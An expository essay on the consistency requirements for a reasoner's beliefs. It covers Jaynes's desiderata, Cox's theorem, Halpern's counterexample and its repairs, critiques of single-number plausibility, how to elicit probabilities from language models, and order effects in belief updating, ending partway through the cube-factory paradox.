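# Consistency requirements for an AGI's reasoning: the same conclusion along every path, and no arbitrary disregard of relevant evidence

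## The two requirements and their origin in Jaynes's reasoning robot

Path independence means that every valid way of reasoning from the same information leads to the same conclusion. The total evidence requirement is that a reasoner base each belief on all the relevant evidence it has. An accountant who adds a column of figures from the top and then again from the bottom relies on path independence. If the totals differ, the accountant knows there is a mistake before finding out which total is wrong. A juror who decides after the prosecution's case and ignores the defence violates the total evidence requirement, even if she never contradicts herself.

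In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003), of Washington University in St. Louis, built both requirements into an imaginary robot. He died in 1998, and G. Larry Bretthorst edited the unfinished book for publication. American Scientist's review of the book, *Honesty in Inference* (2004), calls the principle of maximum entropy his best-known idea. Under this principle, one considers all the probability distributions that agree with what one knows and chooses the one that leaves the most uncertainty. In the preface to a typescript of the book, Jaynes (1995) traces the robot to lectures he gave at Stanford University in 1956 about George Pólya, a mathematician who had studied how his colleagues guess at theorems before they can prove them. Pólya's rules for good guessing were qualitative, and Jaynes wanted quantitative ones.

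### Why a robot

The book opens with a policeman on an empty street at night. He hears a burglar alarm, sees a jewelry store with a broken window, and watches a masked man climb out through it with a bag of jewelry. He concludes at once that the man is dishonest, though this doesn't follow deductively from what he saw. The man might own the store. He might have been walking home from a masquerade party without his key, and gone in to protect his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. The evidence makes dishonesty extremely plausible but not certain. The policeman also draws on past experience. If the police met masked men in broken windows several times a night, and every one of them proved innocent, they would soon stop paying attention.

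Jaynes describes such reasoning with weakened forms of the classical syllogism. In one of them, A implies B, B turns out to be true, and A therefore becomes more plausible. For example, rain by ten o'clock implies clouds before ten, so seeing clouds before ten makes the rain more plausible. This syllogism doesn't specify how much more plausible A becomes, and Jaynes set out to determine that.

Jaynes wrote about a machine to avoid arguments about how people actually think, which he considered emotionally charged and irrelevant. He asked how to build a machine that does useful plausible reasoning by clearly defined principles. He still chose those principles by a human standard, which was that a rational person who found they had broken one would want to revise their thinking. Readers who saw no resemblance between the robot's reasoning and their own were free to reject the robot and design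 another.

The robot handles only propositions that are definitely true or definitely false, even if nobody can find out which. It can reason about whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, but not about which of them wrote better music.

### The desiderata

Jaynes called his three conditions desiderata rather than axioms because they state goals and don't assert anything. Whether a machine can meet all of them together is a mathematical question. The third condition has three parts.

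Desideratum I is that real numbers represent degrees of plausibility. Jaynes called a degree of belief a "plausibility" until he had shown that it obeys the rules of probability. A larger number means greater plausibility, and a tiny change in plausibility changes the number only slightly. He thought the condition practically unavoidable, since a machine has to store its beliefs in some physical quantity such as a voltage. He also conceded that the robot's single number leaves out much of a person's attitude to a proposition, such as whether they find it important, amusing or morally right.

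Desideratum II is qualitative agreement with common sense. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, expresses it as two inequalities. For example, if a new forecast makes rain more plausible, "no rain" must become less plausible. If the forecast also leaves unchanged how plausible a traffic jam is when it rains, "rain and a traffic jam" must not become less plausible. These conditions determine the direction in which beliefs change, but not by how much.

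Desideratum III is consistency, and Jaynes took the word in three everyday senses:

- IIIa: if the robot can reason out a conclusion in more than one way, "every possible way must lead to the same result".
- IIIb: whatever the question, the robot uses every piece of relevant evidence in its possession. It "does not arbitrarily ignore some of the information" and reason from the rest. Jaynes's summary was that the robot is "completely nonideological".
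- IIIc: the robot represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibilities. If its knowledge in two problems is the same except for the labels on the propositions, it must assign the same plausibilities in both.

IIIa is path independence and IIIb is the total evidence requirement. Jaynes classed IIIa with desiderata I and II as "structural" conditions on the inner workings of the robot's brain, and IIIb and IIIc as "interface" conditions on how the robot relates to the outside world. The division explains why he needed both requirements. A robot that ignores half of its evidence can still satisfy IIIa, because every line of reasoning from the other half may lead to the same answer, and using all the evidence does not prevent the robot from violating IIIa by handling it carelessly. IIIb covers only the evidence the robot already has and does not require it to look for more.

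IIIc gives the reasoner its starting probabilities. Toda reads it as the old principle of indifference, under which a reasoner with no reason to favor one possibility over another assigns them equal probability. Deciding when two states of knowledge are equivalent is harder than the example suggests.

The list ends there, which Jaynes said surprised most students. He held that the desiderata allow the robot only one set of rules for handling plausibilities, the ordinary rules of probability. This result builds on a theorem of the physicist R. T. Cox.

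### Conditional probability, the product rule and Bayes' rule

The robot always assesses the plausibility of A given some information B, written A|B. In probability theory, this is the conditional probability P(A|B), the probability of A supposing that B is true.

For example, suppose it rains by ten on 20 of 100 mornings, and all 20 are cloudy beforehand. The other 80 stay dry, and 20 of those are cloudy too. So the probability of rain is 0.2, the probability of clouds given rain is 1, and the probability of clouds given a dry morning is 20/80, or 0.25.

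The product rule gives the probability that two things are both true:

P(rain and clouds) = P(rain) × P(clouds|rain) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

One can equally well start from the clouds. There are 40 cloudy mornings out of 100, and rain follows on 20 of the 40:

P(rain and clouds) = P(clouds) × P(rain|clouds) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

"Rain and clouds" is the same proposition as "clouds and rain", so the two calculations have to agree, and IIIa already appears in the arithmetic. Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(clouds) gives Bayes' rule:

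P(rain|clouds) = P(rain) × P(clouds|rain) / P(clouds) = 0.2 × 1 / 0.4 = 0.5

On seeing clouds, the robot raises its probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5. Replacing an old probability with the probability given the new evidence is called conditioning. The weak syllogism showed only that clouds make rain more plausible, while Bayes' rule gives the amount. That amount depends on how often dry mornings are cloudy. If all 80 dry mornings had been cloudy too, the probability of rain would have stayed at 0.2. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) treats Bayes' rule as a consistency condition on belief, not a factual claim about nature.

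### What counts as a path

"More than one way" in IIIa covers at least four sorts of difference between one piece of reasoning and another.

A path can be a chain of deductions. If 1 February falls on a Monday in a non-leap year, then 1 March is four weeks later and also a Monday. Someone who first steps to 14 February, a Sunday, and then counts another fifteen days must also arrive at a Monday.

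One path to a conclusion is to split the question into cases. Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely she is to be late for work. She can estimate the probability directly, or she can consider whether her train will be late. Say the train runs late with probability 0.3, and she is late for work with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, her overall probability of being late is the sum of her probabilities in the two cases, each weighted by how likely that case is: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If her direct estimate was 0.15, it is inconsistent with the other probabilities she assigned.

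Different orders of evidence are also different paths. Suppose that a barometer falls before 75% of rainy mornings and 25% of dry ones, whether or not there are clouds. A person who sees the clouds first raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.5, and then to 0.75 after seeing that the barometer has fallen. A person who reads the barometer first goes from 0.2 to about 0.43, and then to 0.75 after seeing the clouds. Their intermediate probabilities differ, as they should, because they have seen different evidence at that point. Toda uses the term path independence for this kind of case, in which a reasoner moves from one body of information to a larger one through different intermediate stages.

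Finally, a conclusion should not depend on wording alone. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of every 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of every 100 die. If the patient learns the same thing from both sentences, his estimate of the danger should be the same. IIIa depends on IIIc here, because a reasoner must recognise that two sentences leave it in the same state of knowledge before it can treat them as two routes to one answer.

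In all four cases, path independence applies only to valid routes. A route that contains an arithmetic error or drops a piece of evidence is not valid, so it is not a counterexample. When two routes disagree, at least one step or starting belief is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

### Asking a language model for a probability

Jaynes's robot was imaginary. The closest systems today are large language models, programs that produce text. A developer trains such a model on a huge amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. Many recent models first write a reasoning trace, text in which they work towards the answer.

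Nobody built these programs with a register of plausibilities like the one in the robot's brain. To get a probability from a model, a researcher has to ask it how likely something is. The number it gives, called the elicited probability, need not match anything inside the model.

The simplest method is to ask a model for its probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short invented case files and ended each question with the instruction to respond with only a probability between 0 and 1. One file concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Three news sources have reported on it, and the file includes a record of past reports, some right and some wrong, for two of them. The models had to give the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, a gazette reporting that it will not close, is careful or careless, and the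 probability of closure in each of those two cases. The correct probability that the gazette is careful is 0.258, and the correct probability of closure is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, which is also the correct direct answer.

Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so that no answer could influence another, and asked some of them in three wordings. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) instead includes tests with a series of sub-questions in a single dialogue, each building on the previous result. These tests of consistency are easier, because the model's earlier answers are in the dialogue and it can make later ones match them.

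Another method uses the model's token probabilities instead of the stated number. After a yes-or-no question, for instance, one can take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that this measure depends heavily on the surrounding text, even though it looks more direct. They took answers that five open models had already given to questions from four datasets and computed the token probability of the same answers in different contexts. The answers scored 0.149 on average when placed after the bare question and 0.732 when placed after the prompt that had originally produced them.

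A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compares this method with asking the model to state a distribution over travel destinations. The model gave a very narrow set of answers when asked repeatedly to name a single destination, but it named 34 or 35 destinations when asked once to assign probabilities to them. Counting recovers the model's favourite pick, not its estimate of how likely each option is.

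Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the probability a model states measures anything. They asked each of nine models 16 differently framed questions about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked how well a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the responses. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance they got by inferring the hidden number from all the other responses. It did much worse for weak models. A strong model's stated probability is therefore a reasonable but imperfect measure of the hidden number.

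### Why generality raises the stakes

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the ability to form and pursue complex goals without human instruction on the methods. Breadth is what matters for consistency, because an AGI reasons across all subjects and its conclusions in one must be consistent with its conclusions in another.

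Jaynes observed that most inference programs of his day used ad hoc procedures, chosen because they worked in some special area. Such a procedure might do no harm within that area, but if it conflicts with the rules of probability, it must produce demonstrable inconsistencies once people apply it beyond some restricted area. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many heatstroke patients to expect in July, a power company wants to know the peak demand, and a farmer wants to know the size of the harvest. Three specialised programs could use three different guesses about the weather, and each would still be consistent with itself. A general system that answers all three clients from the same information must base every answer on the same estimate of how hot July is likely to be.

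## The same conclusion along every path, and why it leads to probability

A system that bases all its answers on one set of estimates can still contradict itself if it combines them by a bad rule. Cox's theorem identifies the rules that avoid this. In the version given in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), the theorem assumes numerical degrees of belief, path independence, and agreement with classical logic when everything is certain. The only rules that satisfy these assumptions are those of probability, apart from changes of scale. R. T. Cox published the theorem in 1946, and later authors have altered its assumptions so often that *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* (Van Horn, 2003) uses the name for a family of results.

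### Two propositions

Write AB for "A and B". Suppose the robot wants to know how plausible AB is, given its background information C. Jaynes has it proceed in two steps: it works out how plausible B is, and then how plausible A is supposing that B is true. It doesn't need to know how plausible A would be if B were false, because AB would then be false anyway. The plausibility of AB therefore depends on two numbers, through some function F:

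AB|C = F(A|BC, B|C)

Desideratum I supplies the numbers, but so far F could be almost any function.

Jaynes argues that how plausible it is that A and B are both true depends on how A depends on B, not only on how plausible each is separately. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that this person has a brown right eye, but extremely implausible that both are true. Blue eyes and black hair can be just as plausible separately, and many people have both. A simpler rule that used only the separate plausibilities would give the same answer in both cases, which violates desideratum II, agreement with common sense.

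Jaynes also relied on Myron Tribus, who went through eleven possible forms of the rule and kept only the one above and the version with A and B exchanged. Van Horn found part of this elimination unconvincing. When he checked the candidates himself, four survived. He chose the simplest, but admitted that he had no compelling reason to exclude the others. He knew of nobody who disputed the choice.

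Desideratum II restricts F further. F must be continuous, so that a tiny change in B's plausibility can't make the plausibility of AB jump. F must also be strictly increasing. If B becomes more plausible and the plausibility of A given B stays the same, AB must become more plausible too, unless A is impossible given B.

### Three propositions

Path independence enters when the robot joins three propositions. Leave the background information out of the notation, and let z be the plausibility of C, y that of B given C, and x that of A given B and C. The robot can first join A and B, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in C. Or it can first join B and C, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in A. "A and B and C" is the same proposition however one groups it, so desideratum IIIa requires

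F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and many sensible-looking rules violate it. Suppose a museum wants to open an exhibition around a borrowed painting. The plausibility that the owner lends the painting is 0.5. If the owner lends it, the plausibility that the insurer approves is 0.5, and if both agree, the plausibility that the exhibition opens on time is 0.3. How plausible is it that all three happen?

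Suppose the museum combines two plausibilities by taking the value halfway between their product and the smaller of the two. This rule is continuous and strictly increasing. It also treats certainty and impossibility correctly, since joining a proposition to a certain one leaves its plausibility unchanged and joining it to an impossible one gives zero.

- The museum can join the opening and the approval first. The product of 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.15 and the smaller number is 0.3, so the rule gives 0.225. Joining this with the loan, at 0.5, gives about 0.169.
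- It can also join the approval and the loan first. The product is 0.25 and the smaller number is 0.5, so the rule gives 0.375. Joining this with the opening, at 0.3, gives about 0.206.

The museum has two answers to one question, from the same information. Multiplication gives 0.075 either way.

We can see why the equation leads to multiplication by taking a plausibility a between impossibility and certainty and repeatedly joining it with itself: a, F(a, a), F(a, F(a, a)) and so on. Since the grouping makes no difference, each result depends only on how many copies of a went into it. Joining a result made of three copies with one made of two gives the result made of five. So if we label each result with its number of copies, F adds the labels. Continuity lets us label the plausibilities in between. For example, the value b for which F(b, b) = a counts as half a copy. Because F is strictly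 increasing, different plausibilities get different labels. Replacing each label n with ½ to the power n then turns adding labels into multiplying numbers.

This is only an outline. Niels Henrik Abel studied the equation in 1826, and János Aczél's full solution takes eleven pages. Cox gave a shorter one that assumes F is differentiable, meaning its graph has no corners. According to *The Cox Theorem*, neither Cox nor Jaynes ever justified this assumption except by hand-waving. Aczél's proof doesn't need it.

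The result is the product rule. There is a rescaling w, a function that turns larger plausibilities into larger numbers, such that

w(AB|C) = w(A|BC) × w(B|C)

The rescaling is harmless because robots that use different scales still reach the same conclusions. A robot that stores plausibilities on a scale from 0 to 100 multiplies two of them and divides by 100, while one that stores their logarithms adds them. The rule also fixes the ends of the scale. If A is certain, AB is as plausible as B, so certainty must have the value 1. By a similar argument, impossibility has the value 0, once we choose to let larger numbers stand for greater plausibility.

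Path independence alone does not lead to probability. Suppose the museum takes the smallest plausibility in the chain. It gets 0.3 along both routes, because the smallest of three numbers doesn't depend on the order in which they are compared. Only the requirement that F be strictly increasing excludes this rule. If the loan has plausibility 0.5 and the insurer's approval goes from 0.5 to 0.9, loan and approval together stay at 0.5, although their joint prospects have clearly improved. Van Horn confirms that the rule is consistent with his other requirements if F only has to be nondecreasing, and he notes that some people reject the stronger condition. In *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026), one set of axioms leads to probability if F multiplies, and to a rival called possibility theory if F takes the smaller number.

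### Negation

The remaining rule connects a proposition with its negation. Deriving it requires another premise, that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of "not A" through some function S. Common sense requires S to be continuous and decreasing. Because "not not A" is the same proposition as A, applying S twice must return the original number.

Subtracting from 1 does this, but so does S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x). Choosing between them requires combining negation with the product rule and comparing routes again. Suppose a lighthouse has two keepers, and at least one is always on duty. The older keeper is on duty with plausibility 0.9, and the younger with plausibility 0.5. How plausible is it that both are on duty?

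With the second formula, the plausibility that the younger keeper is off duty is 0.5/1.5 = 0.333. If the younger keeper is off duty, the older is certainly on, so 0.333 is also the plausibility of "older on, younger off". Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.370 for the younger being off given that the older is on. Negating this gives 0.459 for the younger being on given that the older is on, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.414 for both being on.

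Starting from the younger keeper, the same steps give 0.053 for the older being off, 0.105 for the older being off given that the younger is on, 0.810 for the older being on, and 0.405 for both. The two routes therefore give close but different answers. Subtracting from 1 instead gives 0.4 along both routes.

Jaynes shows that the two routes always agree only if

S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m)

for some positive number m. The choice of m makes no difference to the content, because one more rescaling removes it. Define p as w to the power m. The product rule still holds for p, and the rule for negation becomes the sum rule:

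p(A) + p(not A) = 1

The two rules are enough because "and" and "not" can express every other logical combination. The plausibility of "A or B", for instance, must be p(A) + p(B) − p(AB). These are the ordinary rules of probability, which Bruno de Finetti derived in a different way, from the prices of bets.

### Halpern's twelve cases

Cox's derivation has a gap. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) describes a reasoner that satisfies conditions at least as strong as Cox's usual ones but doesn't follow the rules of probability.

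The reasoner has twelve possible cases, in four groups of three, and each case has a weight. The plausibility of some cases given others is ordinarily their share of the weight, exactly as in probability. But whenever the evidence leaves all three cases in the last group open, Halpern moves a tiny amount δ of weight from the first of them to the second. For each group after the first, the table leaves out a factor common to the group's weights.

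| Group | Weights | First case, given the first two | First two cases, given all three | First case, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In every row, F must turn the first two fractions into the last one. We can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. If we combine 3/5 and 5/11 first, group 1 gives 3/11, and group 3 then gives 3/19. If we combine 5/11 and 11/19 first, group 2 gives 5/19, and group 4 then gives (3 − δ)/19. The results differ, so F violates the associativity equation, and no rescaling can turn it into multiplication. Halpern proves that F can still be smooth and strictly increasing, and negation in his example is subtraction from 1.

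The reasoner never notices the conflict, because no three propositions about the twelve cases form a chain with the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. Wherever it can join three propositions in two ways, the answers agree. Desideratum IIIa guarantees the associativity equation only for numbers that occur together in a real chain, but the derivation needs it for all numbers. Jaynes overlooked this, but Cox had explicitly assumed the general equation in 1946, as Halpern acknowledges in a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*.

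The counterexample is a serious objection to the proof, but it is a weak reason to abandon probability. Halpern himself did not suggest doing so, and he conjectured that every function satisfying Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to one that obeys the rules of probability.

### Repairs

The mathematician Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 by adding a density assumption. It requires that, for any three plausibilities, the reasoner has some chain of propositions whose plausibilities come arbitrarily close to them. The conflict in Halpern's example would then appear in an actual chain of propositions. But a finite set of cases has only finitely many plausibilities, so density excludes all finite problems. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that it excludes even the roll of two dice.

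Halpern describes three ways around this. The first is to require the associativity equation and a matching equation for negation to hold for all numbers, but he sees little reason to constrain plausibilities that never occur. The second is to add an unlimited number of irrelevant coin tosses to the problem. The third is to require the same F and S in every subject, so that a chain missing from one subject appears in another.

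Van Horn defends the last of these. He argues that mathematics would have made little progress if every new subject had needed its own rules of logic. He also disputes that a finite problem has only finitely many plausibilities, because the background information can vary without limit. For example, if a point lies somewhere on the edge of a right triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side rises smoothly as the triangle gets taller and narrower, though the proposition stays the same. A general reasoner needs the same rules for every subject anyway. But a digital computer can store only finitely many different numbers, so it can satisfy any of these versions only approximately.

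Terenin and Draper replace density with a condition on repetition, which requires the rules to remain consistent if the same situation occurs again independently. Halpern's reasoner can then take a proposition with plausibility 3/5 from one repetition, one with 5/11 from another and one with 11/19 from a third. These propositions form the missing chain, so a question can now arise to which the reasoner gets two different answers. This repair applies to dice, and it comes closest to the original idea of path independence because it excludes Halpern's rule for giving different answers along two paths to the same question.

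Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, drops F and S altogether. He doesn't assume that plausibilities are real numbers, or even that any two of them are comparable. He asks only that four features of classical logic survive when reasoning becomes uncertain:

- Logically equivalent statements are equally plausible, and replacing the premises by equivalent ones changes nothing.
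- Introducing a new name for something leaves the plausibility of every other statement unchanged.
- So does adding information on an entirely unrelated matter.
- If A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these four conditions he proves that plausibilities behave exactly like probabilities that are fractions of whole numbers. He also shows that the conditions are compatible. The theorem covers finite problems directly and infinite ones only as limits. It also requires the reasoner to recognise every logical equivalence, which is very hard with limited computing power.

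With these repairs, the argument from consistency to probability is sound, but it requires assuming more than agreement between the paths a reasoner happens to meet in a single small problem.

### Can one number express ignorance?

Desideratum I has met more resistance than any of the technical conditions. Glenn Shafer, who developed a rival theory of belief functions, argues that a single number can't fully describe a belief because it leaves out how far one doubts the proposition. In his theory, a person can have little belief in both a proposition and its negation, and someone with no evidence assigns 0 to each.

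Shafer's example is life around the star Sirius. A person who knows nothing about it might divide the possibilities into "life" and "no life" and assign each a probability of 1/2. But the person could also distinguish three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. Assigning these equal probabilities gives life only 1/3, even though the person has learned nothing new about Sirius.

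Van Horn replies, with an argument he thinks originated with Jaynes, that the two lists express different states of knowledge. The longer list leaves out "life but no planets", so whoever writes it already knows that life there requires planets. Different information can lead to different probabilities without inconsistency. But this also means that "complete ignorance" doesn't identify one state of knowledge, and Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many competing ways to represent it.

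A probability of 0.5 can come from long experience or from having no idea. Probability theory can represent this difference, though not in the single number. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and a second, bent coin has never been tossed. A reasoner that starts by treating every possible bias as equally plausible gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. If each coin then lands heads once, the probability rises to about 0.5005 for the familiar coin and 0.667 for the bent one. The updates differ because the reasoner also assigns probabilities to the possible biases, and these reflect how much evidence it has.

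Supporters of using two numbers can answer that this requires probabilities for the biases, which an ignorant reasoner doesn't have either. *The Geometry of Knowing* instead measures ignorance by the gap between how possible a proposition is and how necessary it is, and treats ordinary probability as the case where the gap is zero. Van Horn notes that in practice, a reasoner using such theories can no longer follow the simple rule of choosing the action with the highest expected benefit.

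Van Horn's later theorem doesn't assume that plausibilities are single numbers, so the dispute moves to his fourth condition. Under that condition, if one claim implies another but not the reverse, the first is strictly less plausible. For example, if life around Sirius requires planets, "there is life" implies "there are planets", but not the reverse, so life must be less plausible than planets. Under Shafer's theory, a person with no further evidence gives both claims belief 0 and doubt 0. Anyone who prefers Shafer's account of ignorance must therefore reject the fourth condition. That position is coherent, and the theorem doesn't refute it.

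### Classical logic

The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem presupposes classical logic. According to Terenin and Draper, his point is that the theorem needs the law of the excluded middle, under which "A or not A" is always true, and can fail where that law does not hold.

The assumption is clearest in the treatment of negation. *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* (2015) traces the sum rule to two classical laws, double negation and De Morgan's law that "not both A and B" means "not A or not B". Neither holds in full in intuitionistic logic, where one may assert "A or not A" only with a proof of A or a proof of its negation. Someone who reasons that way has no reason to accept p(A) + p(not A) = 1.

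Van Horn (2017) grants the point but says he set out to extend classical logic, not intuitionistic logic. Jaynes challenged critics to produce a useful result in scientific inference that two-valued logic and his extension of it didn't already contain. He also suspected that any consistent logic with more than two truth values is equivalent to two-valued logic applied to a larger set of propositions.

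Separating uncertainty from vagueness resolves part of the disagreement. If you see Jim sitting at a table, "Jim is over six feet tall" is either true or false, but you don't know which. "Jim is tall" may be only somewhat true even after you measure him. Van Horn (2003) restricts the theorem to statements of the first kind, and suggests replacing a vague statement with a definite one such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This works when the vague statement is evidence, but not when the question is whether Jim is tall. Colyvan's objection therefore limits where the theorem applies, but the theorem still holds for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a plant will close or a patient has a disease.

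### Rules without starting values

Within those limits, the theorem determines how plausibilities must relate to one another, but not what values they should have. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) makes this point about Cox's axioms, which specify only how to calculate one probability from another.

In the example of the cloudy mornings, a robot that starts with a probability of 0.2 for rain moves to 0.5 on seeing clouds, and one that starts with 0.6 moves to 0.86. Both follow the product and sum rules, and neither would get a different answer by taking another valid path from its own starting point, so path independence gives no reason to prefer one robot to the other.

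After deriving the rules, Jaynes acknowledged that he had not yet used the total evidence requirement or desideratum IIIc. He needed both to give the robot its first numbers, and he wrote that turning information into numbers was in general an open-ended problem.

Van Horn's 2017 theorem seems to go further, because it produces definite values. The probability of a statement is the fraction of the possible cases allowed by the premises in which the statement is true. He illustrates this with three boxes of two drawers each. One box holds two gold coins, one holds two silver coins, and one holds a coin of each kind. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. Six arrangements of the three boxes fit what you saw, and the second box is all gold in four of them. The probability that its other drawer also holds gold is therefore 2/3, not 1/2, even though the box must be either the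 all-gold one or the mixed one.

These values depend only on the premises. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected equal weights for all cases because they seem to make learning impossible. If the premises don't connect one toss of a coin with the next, a hundred heads in a row leave the probability of another at 1/2. Van Horn replies that the missing connection belongs in the premises, and shows how to add a hidden quantity, such as the coin's bias, that makes past tosses relevant to future ones. A different premise about the bias gives different predictions from the same tosses, so the reasoner still has to decide what it knows before it counts the cases.

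## When the order of evidence or the wording of a problem changes the answer

Since the rules of probability follow from path independence, a reasoner should get only one answer from the same knowledge. But philosophers and statisticians have found problems in which the answer seems to depend on the order of the evidence, the wording of the question, or how the calculation is done.

### The order of evidence

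When a reasoner becomes certain of each new piece of evidence, the order makes no difference. Suppose it learns E and then F, and wants the probability of a hypothesis H. Conditioning on E changes the probability of any proposition X to P(XE)/P(E). So "H and F" now has probability P(HEF)/P(E), and F has probability P(EF)/P(E). To condition on F as well, the reasoner divides one by the other:

[P(HEF)/P(E)] / [P(EF)/P(E)] = P(HEF)/P(EF)

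If a reasoner learns E first and then F, P(E) cancels and the probability of H is P(HEF)/P(EF). A reasoner that learns F first ends with P(HFE)/P(FE), which is the same number because "E and F" is the same proposition as "F and E". The proof requires only that "E and F" has a probability above zero.

Sometimes the order in which facts emerge is itself evidence. A landlord who mentions the damp before anyone asks gives a tenant different information from one who admits it under questioning. The proof doesn't require the tenant to draw the same conclusion in both cases.

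Rules for combining evidence can look reasonable and still give different answers when the order of the evidence changes. MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program for diagnosing infections, used "certainty factors" between −1 and 1 to express the strength of evidence. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) examines their original definition. Under that definition, evidence with a factor of 0.7 closes 70% of the gap between the current probability and 1, and evidence with a factor of −0.5 halves the current probability. Starting from 0.4, the favourable evidence raises the probability to 0.82 and the unfavourable evidence then lowers it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

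### Uncertain evidence

Often a person learns something without becoming certain of any proposition they could state. Suppose a customs officer reads a smudged label in dim light and comes to think that the parcel is probably from Porto. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If the look changes the probability of E to q, then

new P(H) = P(H|E) × q + P(H|not E) × (1 − q)

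The rule assumes that the look changes how likely E is, but not how likely H is if E is true or if E is false.

Suppose the officer gives a parcel from Porto a 0.6 probability of containing wine, and any other parcel 0.1. She starts with a 0.5 probability that this parcel is from Porto. The look in dim light raises that to 0.8, and a look through a magnifying glass then lowers it to 0.3, which leaves her with a probability of 0.25 for wine. If she uses the magnifying glass first, she ends with 0.8 for Porto and 0.5 for wine. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) says that in such cases the later evidence overwrites the earlier.

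Whether this violates path independence depends on what the officer means by 0.3. If it is her verdict after considering both looks, then a sequence that ends at 0.3 and one that ends at 0.8 express different judgements of the evidence, and they need not agree. But if 0.3 is the probability she would assign from the look through the magnifying glass alone, then adopting it discards the first look, which violates the total evidence requirement.

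The philosopher Hartry Field suggested in 1978 describing what someone learns by how much it changes the odds, rather than by the probability they end up with. The odds of E are P(E) divided by P(not E), so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. From there, moving to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, and moving to 0.3 multiplies them by 3/7. If the officer applies both factors, in either order, the odds become 12/7. This gives a probability of about 0.63 for Porto and 0.42 for wine.

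The same calculation shows that the earlier example went wrong by treating the magnifying glass as much stronger evidence when it came second. It multiplied the odds by 3/7 when it came first, but by 3/28 when it came second and moved the officer's probability from 0.8 to 0.3. *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (Wagner 2022) builds on Field's idea and concludes that the worry about order was unjustified, because learning the same thing means multiplying the odds by the same factor rather than reaching the same probability.

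Jeffrey tried to remove the effect of order with "relevance quotients", each of which is the new probability divided by the old one. Wagner (2022), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, found a subtle error in Jeffrey's account of when they apply. They can't apply everywhere. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a quotient of 1.6, but someone already at 0.8 who multiplied by 1.6 would reach 1.28, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Multiplying the odds by a factor avoids this problem, since the result always converts to a possible probability.

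A factor of 4 also means that the label was four times as likely to look that way in dim light if the parcel came from Porto. The officer could therefore add the proposition "the label looked like this" to her list and condition on it as certain. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, argues that Jeffrey's rule is a special case of ordinary conditioning once we allow such additions, and the proof about order then applies.

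This reply is convincing, but it requires more of the officer than Jeffrey's rule did. She has to separate what each look added from what she already believed, and judge the second look in light of the first. If the same smudge misled her both times, multiplying the two factors counts its effect twice.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is it that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less? Someone who knows nothing else might treat all lengths from 0 to 1 foot as equally likely, which gives 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has faces of a quarter of a square foot. Treating all face areas from 0 to 1 square foot as equally likely therefore gives 1/4, and doing the same with volume gives 1/8.

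Desideratum IIIc seems to require a single answer, because the three descriptions express the same knowledge. The desideratum makes the possibilities in a finite list equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. But the possible lengths don't form a finite list, and equal steps of length don't correspond to equal steps of area.

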